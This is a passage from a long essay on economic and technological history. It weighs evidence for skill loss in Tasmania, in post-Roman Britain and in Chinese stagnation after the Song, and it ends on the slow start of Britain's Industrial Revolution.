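The anthropologist Dwight Read argues in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* that data from hunter-gatherers plainly contradict models of this kind. Read had also claimed that Tasmanian bands were isolated from each other, in which case the flood would hardly have changed how many people anyone could learn from. Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, replies that hunting with dogs spread rapidly across the island, and that stone from one quarry has been found all along the western and northern coasts. But the stone dates from the last 2,500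 years and the dogs came with Europeans, so they are evidence of links within Tasmania, not with the mainland before the flood.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) raise a more damaging objection in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They point out that bone points, the only type of artefact that Tasmanians definitely stopped making, were easy to make. People broke a long bone and rubbed the end on a rough surface. Long after they stopped making bone points, Tasmanians were still making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder. Henrich's model predicts instead that the hardest skills decay first.

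In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answer that tools belong to larger packages, so skill at carving bows is useless without the knowledge of how to make a bowstring. A simple bone point might have disappeared because people had lost the harder craft it served, such as sewing. That is possible, but those same bone tools are the main evidence that Tasmanians ever sewed fitted clothes. Henrich and colleagues left a full answer on Tasmania to a separate paper.

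Defenders of Henrich's model have a stronger case on how people learn. Vaesen and colleagues object that population size stops mattering if everyone copies only their parents or does what most people do. But if learners copy the best person even some of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes more slowly and the critical population size stays the same. Field studies in several small societies suggest that people learn the basics from their parents and later turn to experts. In Vaesen's own earlier tests, reported in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), Henrich's model largely held up under different assumptions.

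Comparisons between living societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside other possible causes of complex technology, and only two found the predicted link. One of the two, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), found that among 40 farming and herding societies, those with larger populations had more numerous and more complex tools. In four of the six negative studies, the only factor that mattered was how risky the environment was.

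Henrich and colleagues reply that the negative studies defined populations too narrowly. The theory concerns everyone who shares knowledge, but one dataset treated nine neighbouring Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, although they intermarried and met for yearly rituals. The criticism is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because researchers seldom know which groups learned from one another.

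### Experiments on group size

In a laboratory, researchers can decide who learns from whom. Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game in which they could make a simple tool for a low reward or a complex tool for a high one. Players saw both demonstrated. Henrich and colleagues report that small groups were much more likely to fall back on the simple tool and permanently lose the complex one.

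Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) varied the number of people each learner could watch. Over ten laboratory generations, learners who could watch five people became steadily better at an image-editing task, while those who could watch only one did not improve. A second experiment began with trained experts at tying knots, and skill declined faster among learners who could watch only one person. In Henrich's formula, cutting the number of people watched from five to one has the same effect as cutting the number of learners from 4,000 to 800, because both divide N by five, though it is unclear whether anyone could find and copy the best of 4,000 people.

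A later experiment had the opposite result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), participants made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. The planes improved over the generations only when participants saw one person's work, possibly because several designs at once were too much to remember. They improved about as much as the planes of people who worked alone, so trial and error may be enough to make a better paper plane, whereas Henrich's model is about skills that need more than trial and error. The experiment also left out cues such as prestige, which Fay, De Kleine and colleagues accept in *Reply to Martens* might help larger groups.

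The experiments make the mechanism believable for difficult tasks, but they can't show that it operated in Tasmania, where the groups were hundreds of times larger and the losses took thousands of years.

### Landmasses that the sea separated

Kremer uses the same floods to test his feedback between people and ideas. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age almost ended contact between several landmasses. If they started with similar technology and similar population densities, the largest had the most people, and should have advanced fastest. These are Kremer's figures for around 1500, when Europeans had just renewed contact with the Americas:

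| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.00068 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers with a large toolkit, and Tasmania had a small toolkit. On Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with population, the four regions that remained inhabited would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order.

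But the comparison covers only four regions, and they differed in much besides size, including their climates and the plants and animals that people could domesticate. The ranking by density is also uncertain at the low end. Kremer concedes that Tasmania was about as densely populated as the mainland, which he attributes to the mainland's deserts. The estimates by Byard and Maxwell-Stewart would make Tasmania two to seven times denser than Kremer's figure for Australia. The comparison fits the idea that large, connected populations advance faster, but it can't separate the effect of population from the other differences between the regions.

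### What carries over to a connected world

Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, a world of 8 billion people could still lose skills in the same way. The population size in his model, N, is the number of people who learn a particular skill from each other, and for a specialised industrial skill that may be a few hundred. Modern societies compensate by copying skills more accurately. Writing, drawings and video help learners make fewer mistakes, machines do some of the work that once required manual skill, and specialists have more time to practise. As Vaesen and colleagues note, specialisation can therefore make a society's technology more complex even though it leaves fewer people to learn each skill from.

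Records do not replace teachers entirely. After contact with Europeans, weavers in Tonga lost a technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition. People later began reconstructing it from a tattered specimen in a museum, according to Henrich and colleagues, but they still had to work out the method. They at least had a finished example, which nobody in Tasmania had once the last bone tools were gone.

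Population size also has a weaker effect in this model than in Kremer's, where a population half as large has half the growth rate. In Henrich's formula, halving N subtracts 0.69β from the change in skill, whether N was 800 or 8 billion. That turns progress into decay only if the population was already close to the minimum needed to maintain the skill. A modern society could easily lose some rare crafts while most of its technology kept improving.

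The world would lose capability broadly only if a common cause shrank thousands of these pools of learners at once, such as a catastrophe that killed most people or cut them off from each other. Kremer doubts that technological loss matters much for the world as a whole, and the Tasmanian record doesn't contradict him. But recovery from such a loss would be harder than it was for ancient Britain, which fell behind after the sea separated it from the continent around 5500 BC. Immigrants brought it farming about 1,500 years later, and then metalworking, from places that had stayed in contact with each other.

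## The Roman Empire and what was lost when it fell

The Roman Empire had tens of millions of people, compared with only a few thousand Tasmanians, yet some of its provinces still lost skills as basic as making a pot on a wheel. At its height in the second century AD, the empire surrounded the Mediterranean. It split into a western and an eastern half in 395, and the western half ended in 476, when Germanic troops overthrew the last emperor in Italy. The eastern half, usually known as the Byzantine Empire, survived until 1453.

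### Measuring an economy without statistics

Wilson (2014), in *Quantifying Roman Economic Performance by Means of Proxies*, rejects every attempt to calculate Roman output per person, because historians don't know the total output or whether the empire had 55 million or 100 million people. They have to rely on physical remains instead.

The most precise of these is lead. Roman silver came from ore that also contained lead. Smelting released some of the lead into the air, and a little of it fell with the snow on Greenland. *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars* (McConnell, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) reports more than 21,000 measurements from an ice core dated to within a year or two. Under the early emperors, emissions rose to nearly four times their level in the last decades of the Roman Republic. They plunged when the Antonine plague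 struck in 165, and the first major recovery came only in about 750.

Lead in the ice is a better record of mining than of the economy. Smelting in the far north of Spain left two to three times as much lead in the ice as the same amount of smelting in the south, and smelting east of the Rhine left up to five times as much. The loss of a few mines in the regions that left the most lead can therefore look like an economic slump. Rome also switched mainly to gold and copper-alloy coins from the late third century, so it needed less new silver even where trade continued.

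Shipwrecks are harder to interpret. The best-known graph covers 1,189 Mediterranean wrecks, many only vaguely dated. If historians place each wreck in the middle of its possible date range, the second century looks busy, because that is the midpoint for every wreck known only to be Roman. If they spread each wreck evenly over its range, the number falls sharply between the first century and the second. Wilson doubts that trade fell then. Merchants were replacing clay jars with wooden barrels, which leave less for divers to find, and better harbours may have prevented some wrecks.

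Counts of animal bones, which some historians use to estimate how much meat people ate, depend on how much earth archaeologists dug at each site. The number of inscriptions on public buildings depends on how fashionable it was to carve donors' names in stone. The best-organised database of these inscriptions covers the Balkans well but Africa and Gaul very poorly.

Pottery is the best guide to what ordinary people had. Broken pots survive almost everywhere, and archaeologists can tell from them when and where the potters worked and how skilled they were. The number of pots found, like the number of bones, depends on how much archaeologists dig, but the quality of the pots does not.

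### What disappeared and what survived

In *The Fall of Rome* (Oxford University Press, 2005), an excerpt from his book, the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins writes that a peasant in Roman northern Italy might eat off tableware from near Naples, store liquids in a North African jar and sleep under a tiled roof. By the seventh century, he reports, the region's standard vessel was a simple bulbous cooking pot. Reviews of the book by BookPage and Thinking Out Aloud (2009) add that tiled roofs and everyday coins almost vanished in the west, and that literacy collapsed.

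The west also largely stopped building in concrete and supplying whole cities with water. Aqueducts needed constant repair, and few western cities could still pay for it. Wilson's study describes a smaller loss, in fish-salting. People salted fish in jars before, during and after the Roman period, but they needed factories with rows of large concrete vats only between the first century BC and the fifth century AD. Production did not return to that scale until the early modern period, or perhaps the nineteenth century.

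ACOUP's *Rome* (2022), an essay on a history blog, describes much continuity in language, religion and literature. In the east, the emperor Justinian was still putting up enormous buildings in the sixth century.

The watermill also outlasted the empire. Historians once thought that it spread only in the early Middle Ages, because few Roman texts mention it. Wilson shows that this scarcity reflects the kinds of text that survive. Monastic charters and saints' lives mention mills, but epic poems do not. The largest number of excavated mills dates from the second and third centuries, and the many early medieval references show that people went on using them. Northern Europe later gained the heavy plough, which could turn over wet clay soils and suited the region better than any Roman tool.

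### How Britain lost the potter's wheel

Britain's losses were the most severe. Ward-Perkins (2005), in *A Return to Prehistory?*, writes that potters there stopped using the wheel in the early fifth century and did not use it again for almost 300 years. Building in mortared stone or brick also disappeared. He allows that mortared building might have gone out of fashion because it was a Roman style of display, but the potter's wheel is just a quick way to make thin-walled pots, and nobody gives that up to make a statement about identity.

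Britain's economy even fell below its pre-Roman level. In the decades before the conquest of AD 43, the south had regional pottery industries, silver coins, coastal trading settlements, and wine and pottery from Gaul. None of these appears reliably in the fifth and sixth centuries. They returned only in about 700, when Ipswich began producing wheel-turned pottery in quantity and trading towns grew up at London and Southampton.

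Ward-Perkins, quoted in Laudator Temporis Acti's *The Danger of Specialization* (2021), explains why the fall went so far. Cheap, good pottery required skilled potters working in volume, safe transport, and a large, scattered market of people with money to spend. It also required hundreds of other people to maintain the roads, boats, wagons, inns and coinage. Roman goods had driven out the simpler local crafts, so when this system failed, people had no local craftsmen to go back to. Thinking Out Aloud adds that less specialised areas kept more of their basic skills.

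A market can quickly become too small to support a workshop. Suppose a workshop needs 500 households as customers and has 3,000 within reach. If danger on the roads halves the distance its pots can travel, it can serve only a quarter of the area, which leaves 750 households. If half of those no longer have any coins, 375 remain and the workshop closes. Its potters still know their craft, but they have no reason to train apprentices, so the skill is lost when they die.

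This differs from Henrich's account of Tasmania, in which people lost the hardest skills first because they copied them imperfectly. In Britain, goldsmiths were making superb jewellery for the ruler buried at Sutton Hoo in the early seventh century, when no potter used a wheel. This was because rulers could still pay goldsmiths, but potters had lost their mass market.

The same grave contained an imported, wheel-made pottery bottle. It was probably prized, though a Roman peasant would have thought it ordinary. Potters in the Rhineland had kept using the wheel throughout, so the knowledge was available a short voyage away, but for three centuries Britain lacked an economy that could support the craft.

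Some archaeologists dispute the word "collapse". Gerrard argues that Roman Britain did not end in a violent cataclysm or an economic collapse. In his view, when the Roman state disappeared, the elite had to rely on warbands instead of civilian culture, and Britain returned to the "small worlds" that had existed throughout Roman rule. This may describe how people experienced the change better than "ruin" does. But small worlds cannot support mass production, so even if Gerrard is right, Britain lost much of its technological capability.

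### Why the western empire fell

Ward-Perkins blames the empire's fall on invasion and the loss of taxes that followed. The empire depended on a professional army paid for by taxes. Once the invasions of the early fifth century had ruined much of Italy and cut off Britain, Gaul and parts of Spain, the government had less money for troops, which made it harder to recover the lost provinces or defend the others. Chicago Boyz quotes Ward-Perkins on the "sudden and dramatic fall" in revenue during that first decade.

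Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, proposes an earlier cause. Societies solve problems by adding specialists, institutions and rules, which Tainter calls complexity. Each addition requires labour, money or energy. People naturally start with the solutions that achieve the most with the fewest resources, so later ones require more and achieve less. Eventually a society may use so many resources to maintain itself that it can't cope with the next crisis.

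Rome is Tainter's main example. Conquest paid well at first, because the Romans seized wealth that other peoples had saved. Afterwards they had to govern and defend each province out of farm taxes that barely covered ordinary costs. In AD 64 Nero reduced the silver in the main coin from 98 to 93 percent, and later emperors cut it further, to less than 4 percent. Between 235 and 284 there were 26 legitimate emperors and perhaps 50 usurpers. The government survived by doubling the army and raising taxes, but the taxes drove peasants off the land, and the extra spending only preserved what Rome already had.

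The Byzantines later did the reverse and cut the cost of their state. After losing their richest provinces to the Arabs in the seventh century, they halved military pay, then gave soldiers land instead of wages and merged civil government into the army. Education shrank to basic literacy and arithmetic. The savings allowed the state to recover, and after 840 its territory nearly doubled.

Tainter's theory explains why the western empire had so little in reserve, but it is hard to test because nobody can measure complexity or show when its returns became too low. The eastern half had a similar government in the fifth century and survived, so high costs alone can't explain the fall of the west. Invasion better explains the timing. Ward-Perkins also said in Meet Innovators' *Why Did The Roman Empire Fall?* that the Roman economy did not need constant expansion.

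The historian Kyle Harper, in *The Fate of Rome*, blames climate change and pandemics for the empire's fall. The latest evidence for this view comes from *Climate change, society, and pandemic disease in Roman Italy* (Zonneveld, Harper and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructs temperatures from fossil algae in the seabed off southern Italy, with one sample for about every three years. The climate was warm and stable until about AD 100 and noticeably cooler after 130. Cold spells coincided with the Antonine plague, the Plague of Cyprian in the mid-third century and the Plague of Justinian, which began in 541.

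Three coincidences suggest a link, but there are counterexamples. *Past pandemics and climate variability across the Mediterranean* mentions the cooling after a huge eruption in 43 BC, but no known pandemic followed it. *Settlement, environment, and climate change in SW Anatolia* found that one region turned dry at least a century before its settlements declined, and that its people had prospered in earlier dry periods.

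Historians also dispute the death tolls. Haldon, Elton and colleagues (2018), in *Plagues, climate change, and the end of an empire*, object that Harper ignored a major controversy over the Antonine plague, and that Egyptian papyri contain no matching evidence for the Plague of Cyprian. The usual estimate is that the Plague of Justinian killed between a quarter and a half of the Mediterranean population. *The Justinianic Plague* argues that this estimate rests on a few texts, and that papyri, coins, inscriptions and pollen don't support it.

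However many people it killed, Justinian's plague came too late to explain the fall of the western empire or the loss of the potter's wheel in Britain. The Antonine plague came three centuries before the western empire ended, so it was at most a distant cause. Disease and cold may well have weakened Rome, but British potters lost their markets because Roman rule ended. The Roman state had provided the safe roads, the coins and the army spending that those markets depended on, and losing it caused otherwise unrelated crafts to fail.

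### Growth before the collapse

Roman growth had probably stopped long before the empire fell. Wilson sees some evidence that population and output per person both rose from about 50 BC to AD 150. The lead record starts to fall in the 160s, and the total capacity of the known fish-salting factories peaks in the late second century. The western empire therefore lasted about three hundred years after its best period of growth.

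Even that growth was slow compared with the 2 percent a year per person in today's most advanced economies. If total output had risen fourfold over those two centuries, as lead emissions did, it would have grown by 0.7 percent a year, including population growth. This is a generous guess, since part of the rise in lead was a recovery from civil war.

It is not clear whether Roman growth would have continued without the plague. According to Wilson, the growth may have been either a one-off gain from uniting the Mediterranean under one government or a lasting process that outside shocks cut short. The first seems more likely. Peace, shared coinage and safe shipping let people use existing techniques on a larger scale, and an empire can gain from this only once. Romans also adopted new machines, such as the watermill, but these records contain no evidence of a steady supply of inventions. Rome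 probably reached a higher level of prosperity and then lost it, but was probably not about to begin an industrial revolution.

### How far the loss reached and how long it lasted

Coins are the best evidence of which regions lost and which gained. Boehm and Chaney (2026), in *Trade and the End of Antiquity*, collected records of nearly half a million coins buried between 325 and 950. Coins pass from buyers to sellers, so the mix of mints in a hoard is evidence of trade between regions. A model can turn this evidence into estimates of each region's consumption. The estimates are less reliable where soldiers or tax collectors, rather than merchants, carried the coins.

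| Region | Decline | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Britain | Early fifth century | Back to its pre-Roman level by about 700 |
| Italy and southern France | Consumption falls from the fourth century | Some towns, trade and local industries persist |
| North-western Europe | Pottery gets worse after Roman rule | Consumption rises steeply in the seventh and eighth centuries |
| Byzantine heartlands | Consumption falls from the seventh century | Territory nearly doubles after 840 |
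| Syria and Iraq | None before the eighth century | Consumption peaks in the eighth century |

Boehm and Chaney also found that severe droughts reduced a region's consumption, while local battles and outbreaks of Justinian's plague had no detectable effect. The result for battles is compatible with Ward-Perkins's explanation, because a province could lose its coins and customers without any fighting nearby.

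By the end of the ninth century, the lands from Islamic Spain to northern France were the richest in the study. Ward-Perkins thinks the west did not match the quality, quantity and reach of Roman pottery again until perhaps the fourteenth century, some 800 years later. Both can be true, because a region's total consumption can recover through a larger population and richer lords long before peasants can again buy good tableware from several hundred miles away. Mining recovered between these dates. In *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives*, an index of lead pollution falls from about 63 to 42 in the period from 500 to 1000, then rises to about 91 in the High Middle Ages.

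The loss remained regional because the eastern half of the empire had its own taxes, army and capital. When it later lost Syria and Egypt, the Arab states that took them over kept their economies running. The technological frontier moved east for a few centuries while western Europe fell behind. Western Europe never became a single empire again, and some historians think the rivalry between its states helped it grow faster much later.

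## Song China and the centuries after it

Rome's western provinces lost skills and took centuries to recover them. China lost few important techniques after the eleventh century, but its technology stopped advancing. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279) it was probably the most advanced country in the world. By 1800 its people were, on the best available estimates, poorer than their ancestors eight centuries earlier, and north-western Europe had overtaken them.

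Three conquests divide the period. The Jurchens, from what is now north-eastern China, took the north from the Song in 1127. The Mongols completed their conquest of the rest in 1279 and ruled until the Ming dynasty drove them out in 1368. The Manchus, who founded the Qing dynasty, captured Beijing in 1644 and ruled until the early twentieth century.

### What Song China could do

Printers under the Song carved about 130,000 wooden blocks for a single edition of the Buddhist scriptures, and in the 1040s Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay. A military manual of 1044 contains the earliest known recipes for gunpowder. The official Shen Kuo described a magnetic compass needle in 1088, and Chinese pilots were steering by compass early in the twelfth century. The government began issuing paper money in 1024. Kaifeng, the northern capital, and Hangzhou, the later southern capital, may each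 have had around a million people at their height. A treatise of 1313, written under Mongol rule, describes a water-powered machine with 32 spindles that spun about 60 kilograms of hemp thread in 24 hours. English mills did not spin cotton by water power until the 1770s.

Historians disagree most about iron. The usual figure for output in 1078, 125,000 tons, comes from the historian Robert Hartwell, and Asia for Educators' *Song Dynasty China* gives it as six times the output of 800. The surviving records list only about 3,300 tonnes delivered to the state. Hartwell assumed that these were a 10 percent tax on one of several parts of the industry, and estimated the rest. The historian Donald Wagner questions whether anyone can work out total production from tax and quota receipts. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2018), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, prefer about 13,500 tons, which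 the historian Liu Sen reached by adding up the iron that the government bought or made into coins.

Hartwell's total comes to about 1.3 kilograms of iron per person for a population of some 93 million, and Liu's to about 150 grams. Liu's method seems to leave out iron that smiths sold privately, so the true figure may lie in between. The industry wasn't backward even if the low estimate is right, since some Chinese ironmasters were already smelting with coke. In *The traditional Chinese iron industry and its modern fate*, Wagner still judges that China had the world's largest and most efficient iron industry until about 1700.

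### Output per person from 980 to 1840

Chinese officials counted households and fields for tax, so historians can try to estimate China's output, which Wilson thought impossible for Rome. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021), in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, estimate output by decade for most of the period from 980 to 1840. They multiply cultivated land by grain yields to get farm output, which was about two thirds of the economy, and add separate series for industry and services. The last column of the table converts their index into 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. Bare subsistence is about $400.

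| Year | Population | Total output (1840 = 100) | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 37 million | 12.5 | $830 |
| 1020 | 49 million | 20.4 | $1,020 |
| 1120 | 125 million | 37.0 | $730 |
| 1400 | 72 million | 22.2 | $770 |
| 1600 | 160 million | 51.4 | $790 |
| 1700 | 138 million | 57.6 | $1,030 |
| 1800 | 342 million | 89.8 | $650 |
| 1840 | 412 million | 100.0 | $600 |

Output per person rose by 23 percent between 980 and 1020, but was back to its earlier level by 1090. In the figures for the Ming period, it stayed between about $730 and $860. It reached a second peak around 1700, then fell by 42 percent over the next 140 years. Total output still grew eightfold between 980 and 1840, while the population grew elevenfold.

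Broadberry and colleagues judge that their estimates of output per person could be off by 5 to 15 percent in either direction under the Song and Ming, and by less than 5 percent under the Qing. Solar's *China's GDP* (2021) showed that these margins may be too narrow. The original estimates implied that government made up more than 35 percent of the economy in the early Ming, which is implausible for any pre-industrial state. Correcting this lowered Ming output per person by an average of 14 percent in Broadberry and colleagues' own revision, and by 15 to 25 percent in Solar's. Solar also doubts the 1700 peak in output per person, because the population figure for that year may be too low and historians describe the preceding decades as a depression. Broadberry and colleagues reply that other recent population estimates are close to theirs.

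Deng and O'Brien (2016), in *China's GDP Per Capita from the Han Dynasty to Communist Times*, go further and conclude that estimates in international dollars are unfit for comparing China's income across such long periods. The industrial figures certainly aren't much use for measuring invention, because Broadberry and colleagues assume that textile output grew in line with population, so a better spinning machine would not affect their series. But industry was less than a tenth of the economy, and neither side in the dispute finds a lasting rise in output per person.

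### Growth without better technology

Technology can advance even while output per person falls. If the gains went into feeding more people, as in Kremer's model, China's elevenfold rise in population could reflect great progress. It could also mean that more people were farming more land in the same way.

A rough calculation can separate the two. China had 660 million mu of cultivated land in 1072 and 830 million in 1600 (a mu is a fifteenth of a hectare), but land per person fell from about 8.3 mu to 5.2. If land has a weight of one third in production, as in the earlier example of Kremer's model, this fall should have cut output per person by 14 percent. Output per person is estimated to have fallen by the same 14 percent between 1070 and 1600, which implies that technology did not improve. Even if the output estimates were off by 15 percent, technology could have improved by only about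 0.03 percent a year. By this measure, China's technology stagnated for five centuries, although total output grew by two thirds.

Some techniques did improve. Average grain yields rose by about half between 1402 and 1812, though much of this probably came from extra labour on each field. When salt makers ran short of fuel for boiling brine in the fifteenth century, they began to evaporate it in the sun. Qing salt makers later perfected the method and drilled better wells. These improvements to existing industries were useful, but too small and too infrequent to outpace population growth.

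This counts against the idea that more people are enough to speed up growth. In 1700 China had 138 million people and Great Britain 6.2 million, yet the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. As Kremer's defenders could point out, British inventors drew on ideas from the whole of Europe and beyond, but even Europe as a whole had no more people than China. A large population clearly wasn't enough for fast growth, though it may be necessary.

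Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, uses the word "efflorescence" for a burst of growth that raises population, living standards and technology together but does not lead to an industrial society. His examples include medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and Qing China. Broadberry (2020), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, applies the word to the Northern Song and the Ming. He objects, however, that it covers both economies that shrink again after each burst and economies that keep their gains and build on them in the next.

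Keeping gains makes a large difference over a few centuries. An economy that grows by 0.5 percent a year for 40 years and then loses the gain over the next 40 ends where it began. If it holds the gain instead, it is 22 percent richer after each cycle and 2.7 times as rich after five. Broadberry finds that Britain and the Netherlands pulled ahead from the fourteenth century mainly because their economies shrank less often, not because they grew faster when they did grow. China lost its gains from around 1020 and 1700.

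### Whether the Mongol conquest stopped growth

Between 1120 and 1400, China's population fell from 125 million to 72 million and its total output fell by 40 percent. Output did not pass its old level until about 1500. The Mongols did enormous damage, but they were not responsible for all of this decline, because the same period includes the Jurchen invasion, epidemics and the civil wars that ended Mongol rule.

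But the Mongol conquest came too late to have started the stagnation. By 1120, before the Mongols were a threat to China, output per person had already fallen by more than a quarter from its peak, and in 1400 it was slightly higher than in 1120. China then had more than four centuries to resume its advance. *Was There a "Thirteenth-and-Fourteenth-Century Turning-Point"?* rejects the idea that growth changed course in those centuries. The conquest reduced population and total output, but something else must explain why China recovered to its old level and no further.

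### Elvin's high-level equilibrium trap

The best-known answer comes from the historian Mark Elvin, who argued in 1973 that Chinese farming had become too good for its own later progress. The argument runs as follows:

1. Farmers adopted the best methods available without modern science, including irrigation, careful manuring and fast-ripening rice.
2. Population grew until most of the extra food went on feeding people, so little was left over to invest or to spend on manufactured goods.
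3. Labour became cheap, while land, wood and metal became expensive, so machines that saved labour no longer paid.
4. Cheap water transport and efficient markets relieved local shortages, which removed another reason to invent.

Suppose a spinning machine costs 40 silver coins a year and does the work of four people. If each worker earns 15 coins a year, the machine saves 60 in wages and is worth buying. If each earns 8, it saves only 32, and a sensible merchant hires spinners instead. This account is appealing largely because it doesn't require anyone to be ignorant or hostile to change.

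The trap explanation fits the Qing period well. Population tripled between 1700 and 1840, the supply of land did not keep up, and living standards fell. The explanation is less convincing for the whole eight centuries. War and famine killed perhaps a fifth of the population in the mid-seventeenth century, and Solar cites an estimate that real wages rose by 150 percent between the 1640s and the 1660s. If expensive labour were enough to escape the trap, machines should have started to spread then. The chaos of those decades makes them an imperfect test, but output per person was still high in 1700 and no wave of mechanisation followed.

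Elvin's trap also leaves out regional differences. Stephen Broadberry and Hanhui Guan report for VoxChina that output per person in the Yangzi Delta, the area around modern Shanghai, was 52 to 67 percent above the national average under the Ming and Qing. The delta's merchants had money to invest. Cheap labour is also no reason to avoid inventions that save fuel or create new products. The trap probably worsened stagnation that had already begun, but a return to high wages might not have restarted growth.

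### Examinations and the location of coal

Civil service examinations alone can't explain why China was less inventive after the Song. Chinese governments chose most of their officials by examination, and ambitious families had their sons spend years studying the Confucian classics. Some economists argue that this drew the ablest people away from science and invention. But the Song greatly expanded the examinations during China's most inventive period, and Shen Kuo, who described the compass needle, had passed them. The later system may have been more harmful, since far more candidates competed for roughly the same number of posts.

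Coal is a better explanation for the change. Kaifeng was within reach of the northern coalfields, and Song ironworks there used coke. After the wars, population and wealth were concentrated in the south, while most of the coal was in the north. Goldstone (2015), in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, dismisses this kind of argument, saying that England built its industry on cotton from thousands of kilometres away and that coal was plentiful in many parts of Europe and Asia. The comparison with cotton is weak, because a ton of cotton is worth far more than a ton of coal and so can be transported much farther at a profit. The second objection is stronger, because although distance made coal expensive in the delta, people living near the mines could still have developed better ways to use it.

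### How one court ended the treasure voyages

Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming court sent seven fleets under the admiral Zheng He to South-East Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. The first carried about 27,000 men. No European state could have done anything similar. A new emperor suspended the voyages in 1424, his successor allowed one more, and then the court ended them permanently. It had also banned private overseas trade, so merchants could not legally take over. Because the court chose to end the voyages, within a few generations China no longer had the ships or crews for such expeditions.

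The government had practical reasons for the decision. The fleets were expensive and earned little, and the government's paper money was collapsing in value. The court had moved its capital to Beijing, close to the Mongol frontier, and needed the money for defence. After engineers reopened the Grand Canal in 1415, grain could reach Beijing without a sea voyage. Officials also disliked the voyages because eunuchs, their rivals at court, ran them.

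Stopping the voyages did not damage the wider economy. The index of total output was 26.8 in 1430 and 27.0 in 1440. China lost whatever its sailors might have found later, which nobody can measure. Christopher Columbus, by contrast, could take his plan to the Spanish crown after the king of Portugal turned it down.

Other decisions by the central government had a greater effect on ordinary industry. Qiu Jun, a Ming official, estimated that metal output was only a tenth to a fifth of its level under the previous dynasty. Output fell mainly because the state was making fewer weapons and far fewer coins, but the state also banned private production, and private firms made up the loss only after the Qing lifted the ban. The Qing banned maritime trade from 1661 to 1683. Because the empire was unified, each of these bans applied everywhere at once.

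### Rivalry between states

The historian Eric Jones argued that Europe's mountains and seas kept it divided into separate states, and that military competition between them encouraged progress. This gives optimists a general argument against permanent stagnation. Suppose each of ten states has a 50 percent chance of rejecting some useful technology. If they decide independently, all ten will reject it only about once in a thousand times, compared with half the time for a single state. If even one accepts it, the others must copy it or fall behind.

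Chinese history gives this argument some support. The Song were at their most inventive while they faced strong neighbours, and gunpowder weapons passed quickly between the rivals. Song armies used them against the Jurchens, the Jurchens used them against the Mongols, and the Mongols adopted them too. The Ming and Qing had enemies on the steppe, but for long periods they had no neighbour of comparable wealth or skill.

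Goldstone objects that southern India and South-East Asia also had many separate states, divided by sea and mountains, which fought for centuries without starting modern growth. War also destroys capital and raises taxes. He points out that if China had industrialised first, historians would now credit its peace, low taxes and huge unified market, which is a fair warning against reasoning backwards from the result. His examples show that rivalry between states is not enough to start modern growth, though it may still have helped.

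A more serious weakness is that rivalry can end. The Mongols, the most successful competitors in Asia, conquered both the Jurchens and the Song and so ended the competition between them. Europe had no equivalent conquest after Rome, but nothing guaranteed this. Rival states may also reject the same technology for the same reason, or agree to stop developing it. So competition makes a permanent halt unlikely only while there are several states, none can absorb the rest, and they continue to disagree.

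### What ended the plateau

Outsiders ended China's stagnation, but slowly. British warships forced several Chinese ports open to trade in 1842, and from the 1860s Chinese officials and merchants imported steamships, arms factories and textile machinery. Yet growth accelerated dramatically only in the late 1970s, when the government loosened its control of farming and business. Brandt and Rawski, in *China's Great Boom as a Historical Process*, call this the largest growth spurt in recorded history. They attribute the delay of more than a century in making full use of foreign technology to political constraints within China.

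If growth stalled worldwide, there would be no better foreign technology to import. Something close to this may already have happened. Broadberry and Guan estimate that output per person around Kaifeng in about 1080 was just over $1,850, though they describe the figure as speculative. In 1700 the richest country in Europe was the Netherlands, at $1,849. Both places were at the frontier in their time, so on these figures income at the frontier was no higher in 1700 than it had been more than six hundred years earlier. Broadberry and colleagues think pre-industrial economies could not get much beyond $2,000 per person because they had too little energy.

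Growth resumed after that plateau without help from any outside civilisation, when Britain learned to get mechanical power from coal. Goldstone thinks the combination of conditions that made this possible was unlikely to have arisen anywhere else.

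## Whether Britain's Industrial Revolution was bound to happen

Between about 1760 and 1850, Britain moved from hand tools and workshops to machines and factories. This Industrial Revolution began the largest known rise in the growth rate. If Goldstone is right that its causes were unlikely to come together anywhere else, modern growth started by luck. Other scholars think it had to start somewhere eventually, and some think it had to start in Britain. These claims are easy to confuse, but a change can be bound to happen without being bound to happen in a particular place or century.

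### How slowly growth sped up

People have innovated since ancient times, but innovation has sustained economic growth only recently, according to the Nobel Prize Committee's *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025). According to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), incomes in England and Sweden hardly rose between 1300 and 1700, despite windmills and the printing press. Over the past 200 years, income per person in both countries has grown by about 1.5 percent a year, which doubles it every 47 years.

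Britain's economy grew slowly for decades after the Industrial Revolution began. *Industrialization* (Crafts 2014) puts the growth of output at less than 2 percent a year until the second quarter of the nineteenth century. Population growth had risen to 1.4 percent a year, so output per person rose slowly. Growth in total factor productivity reached only 0.7 percent a year. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed 13.4 percent of workers.

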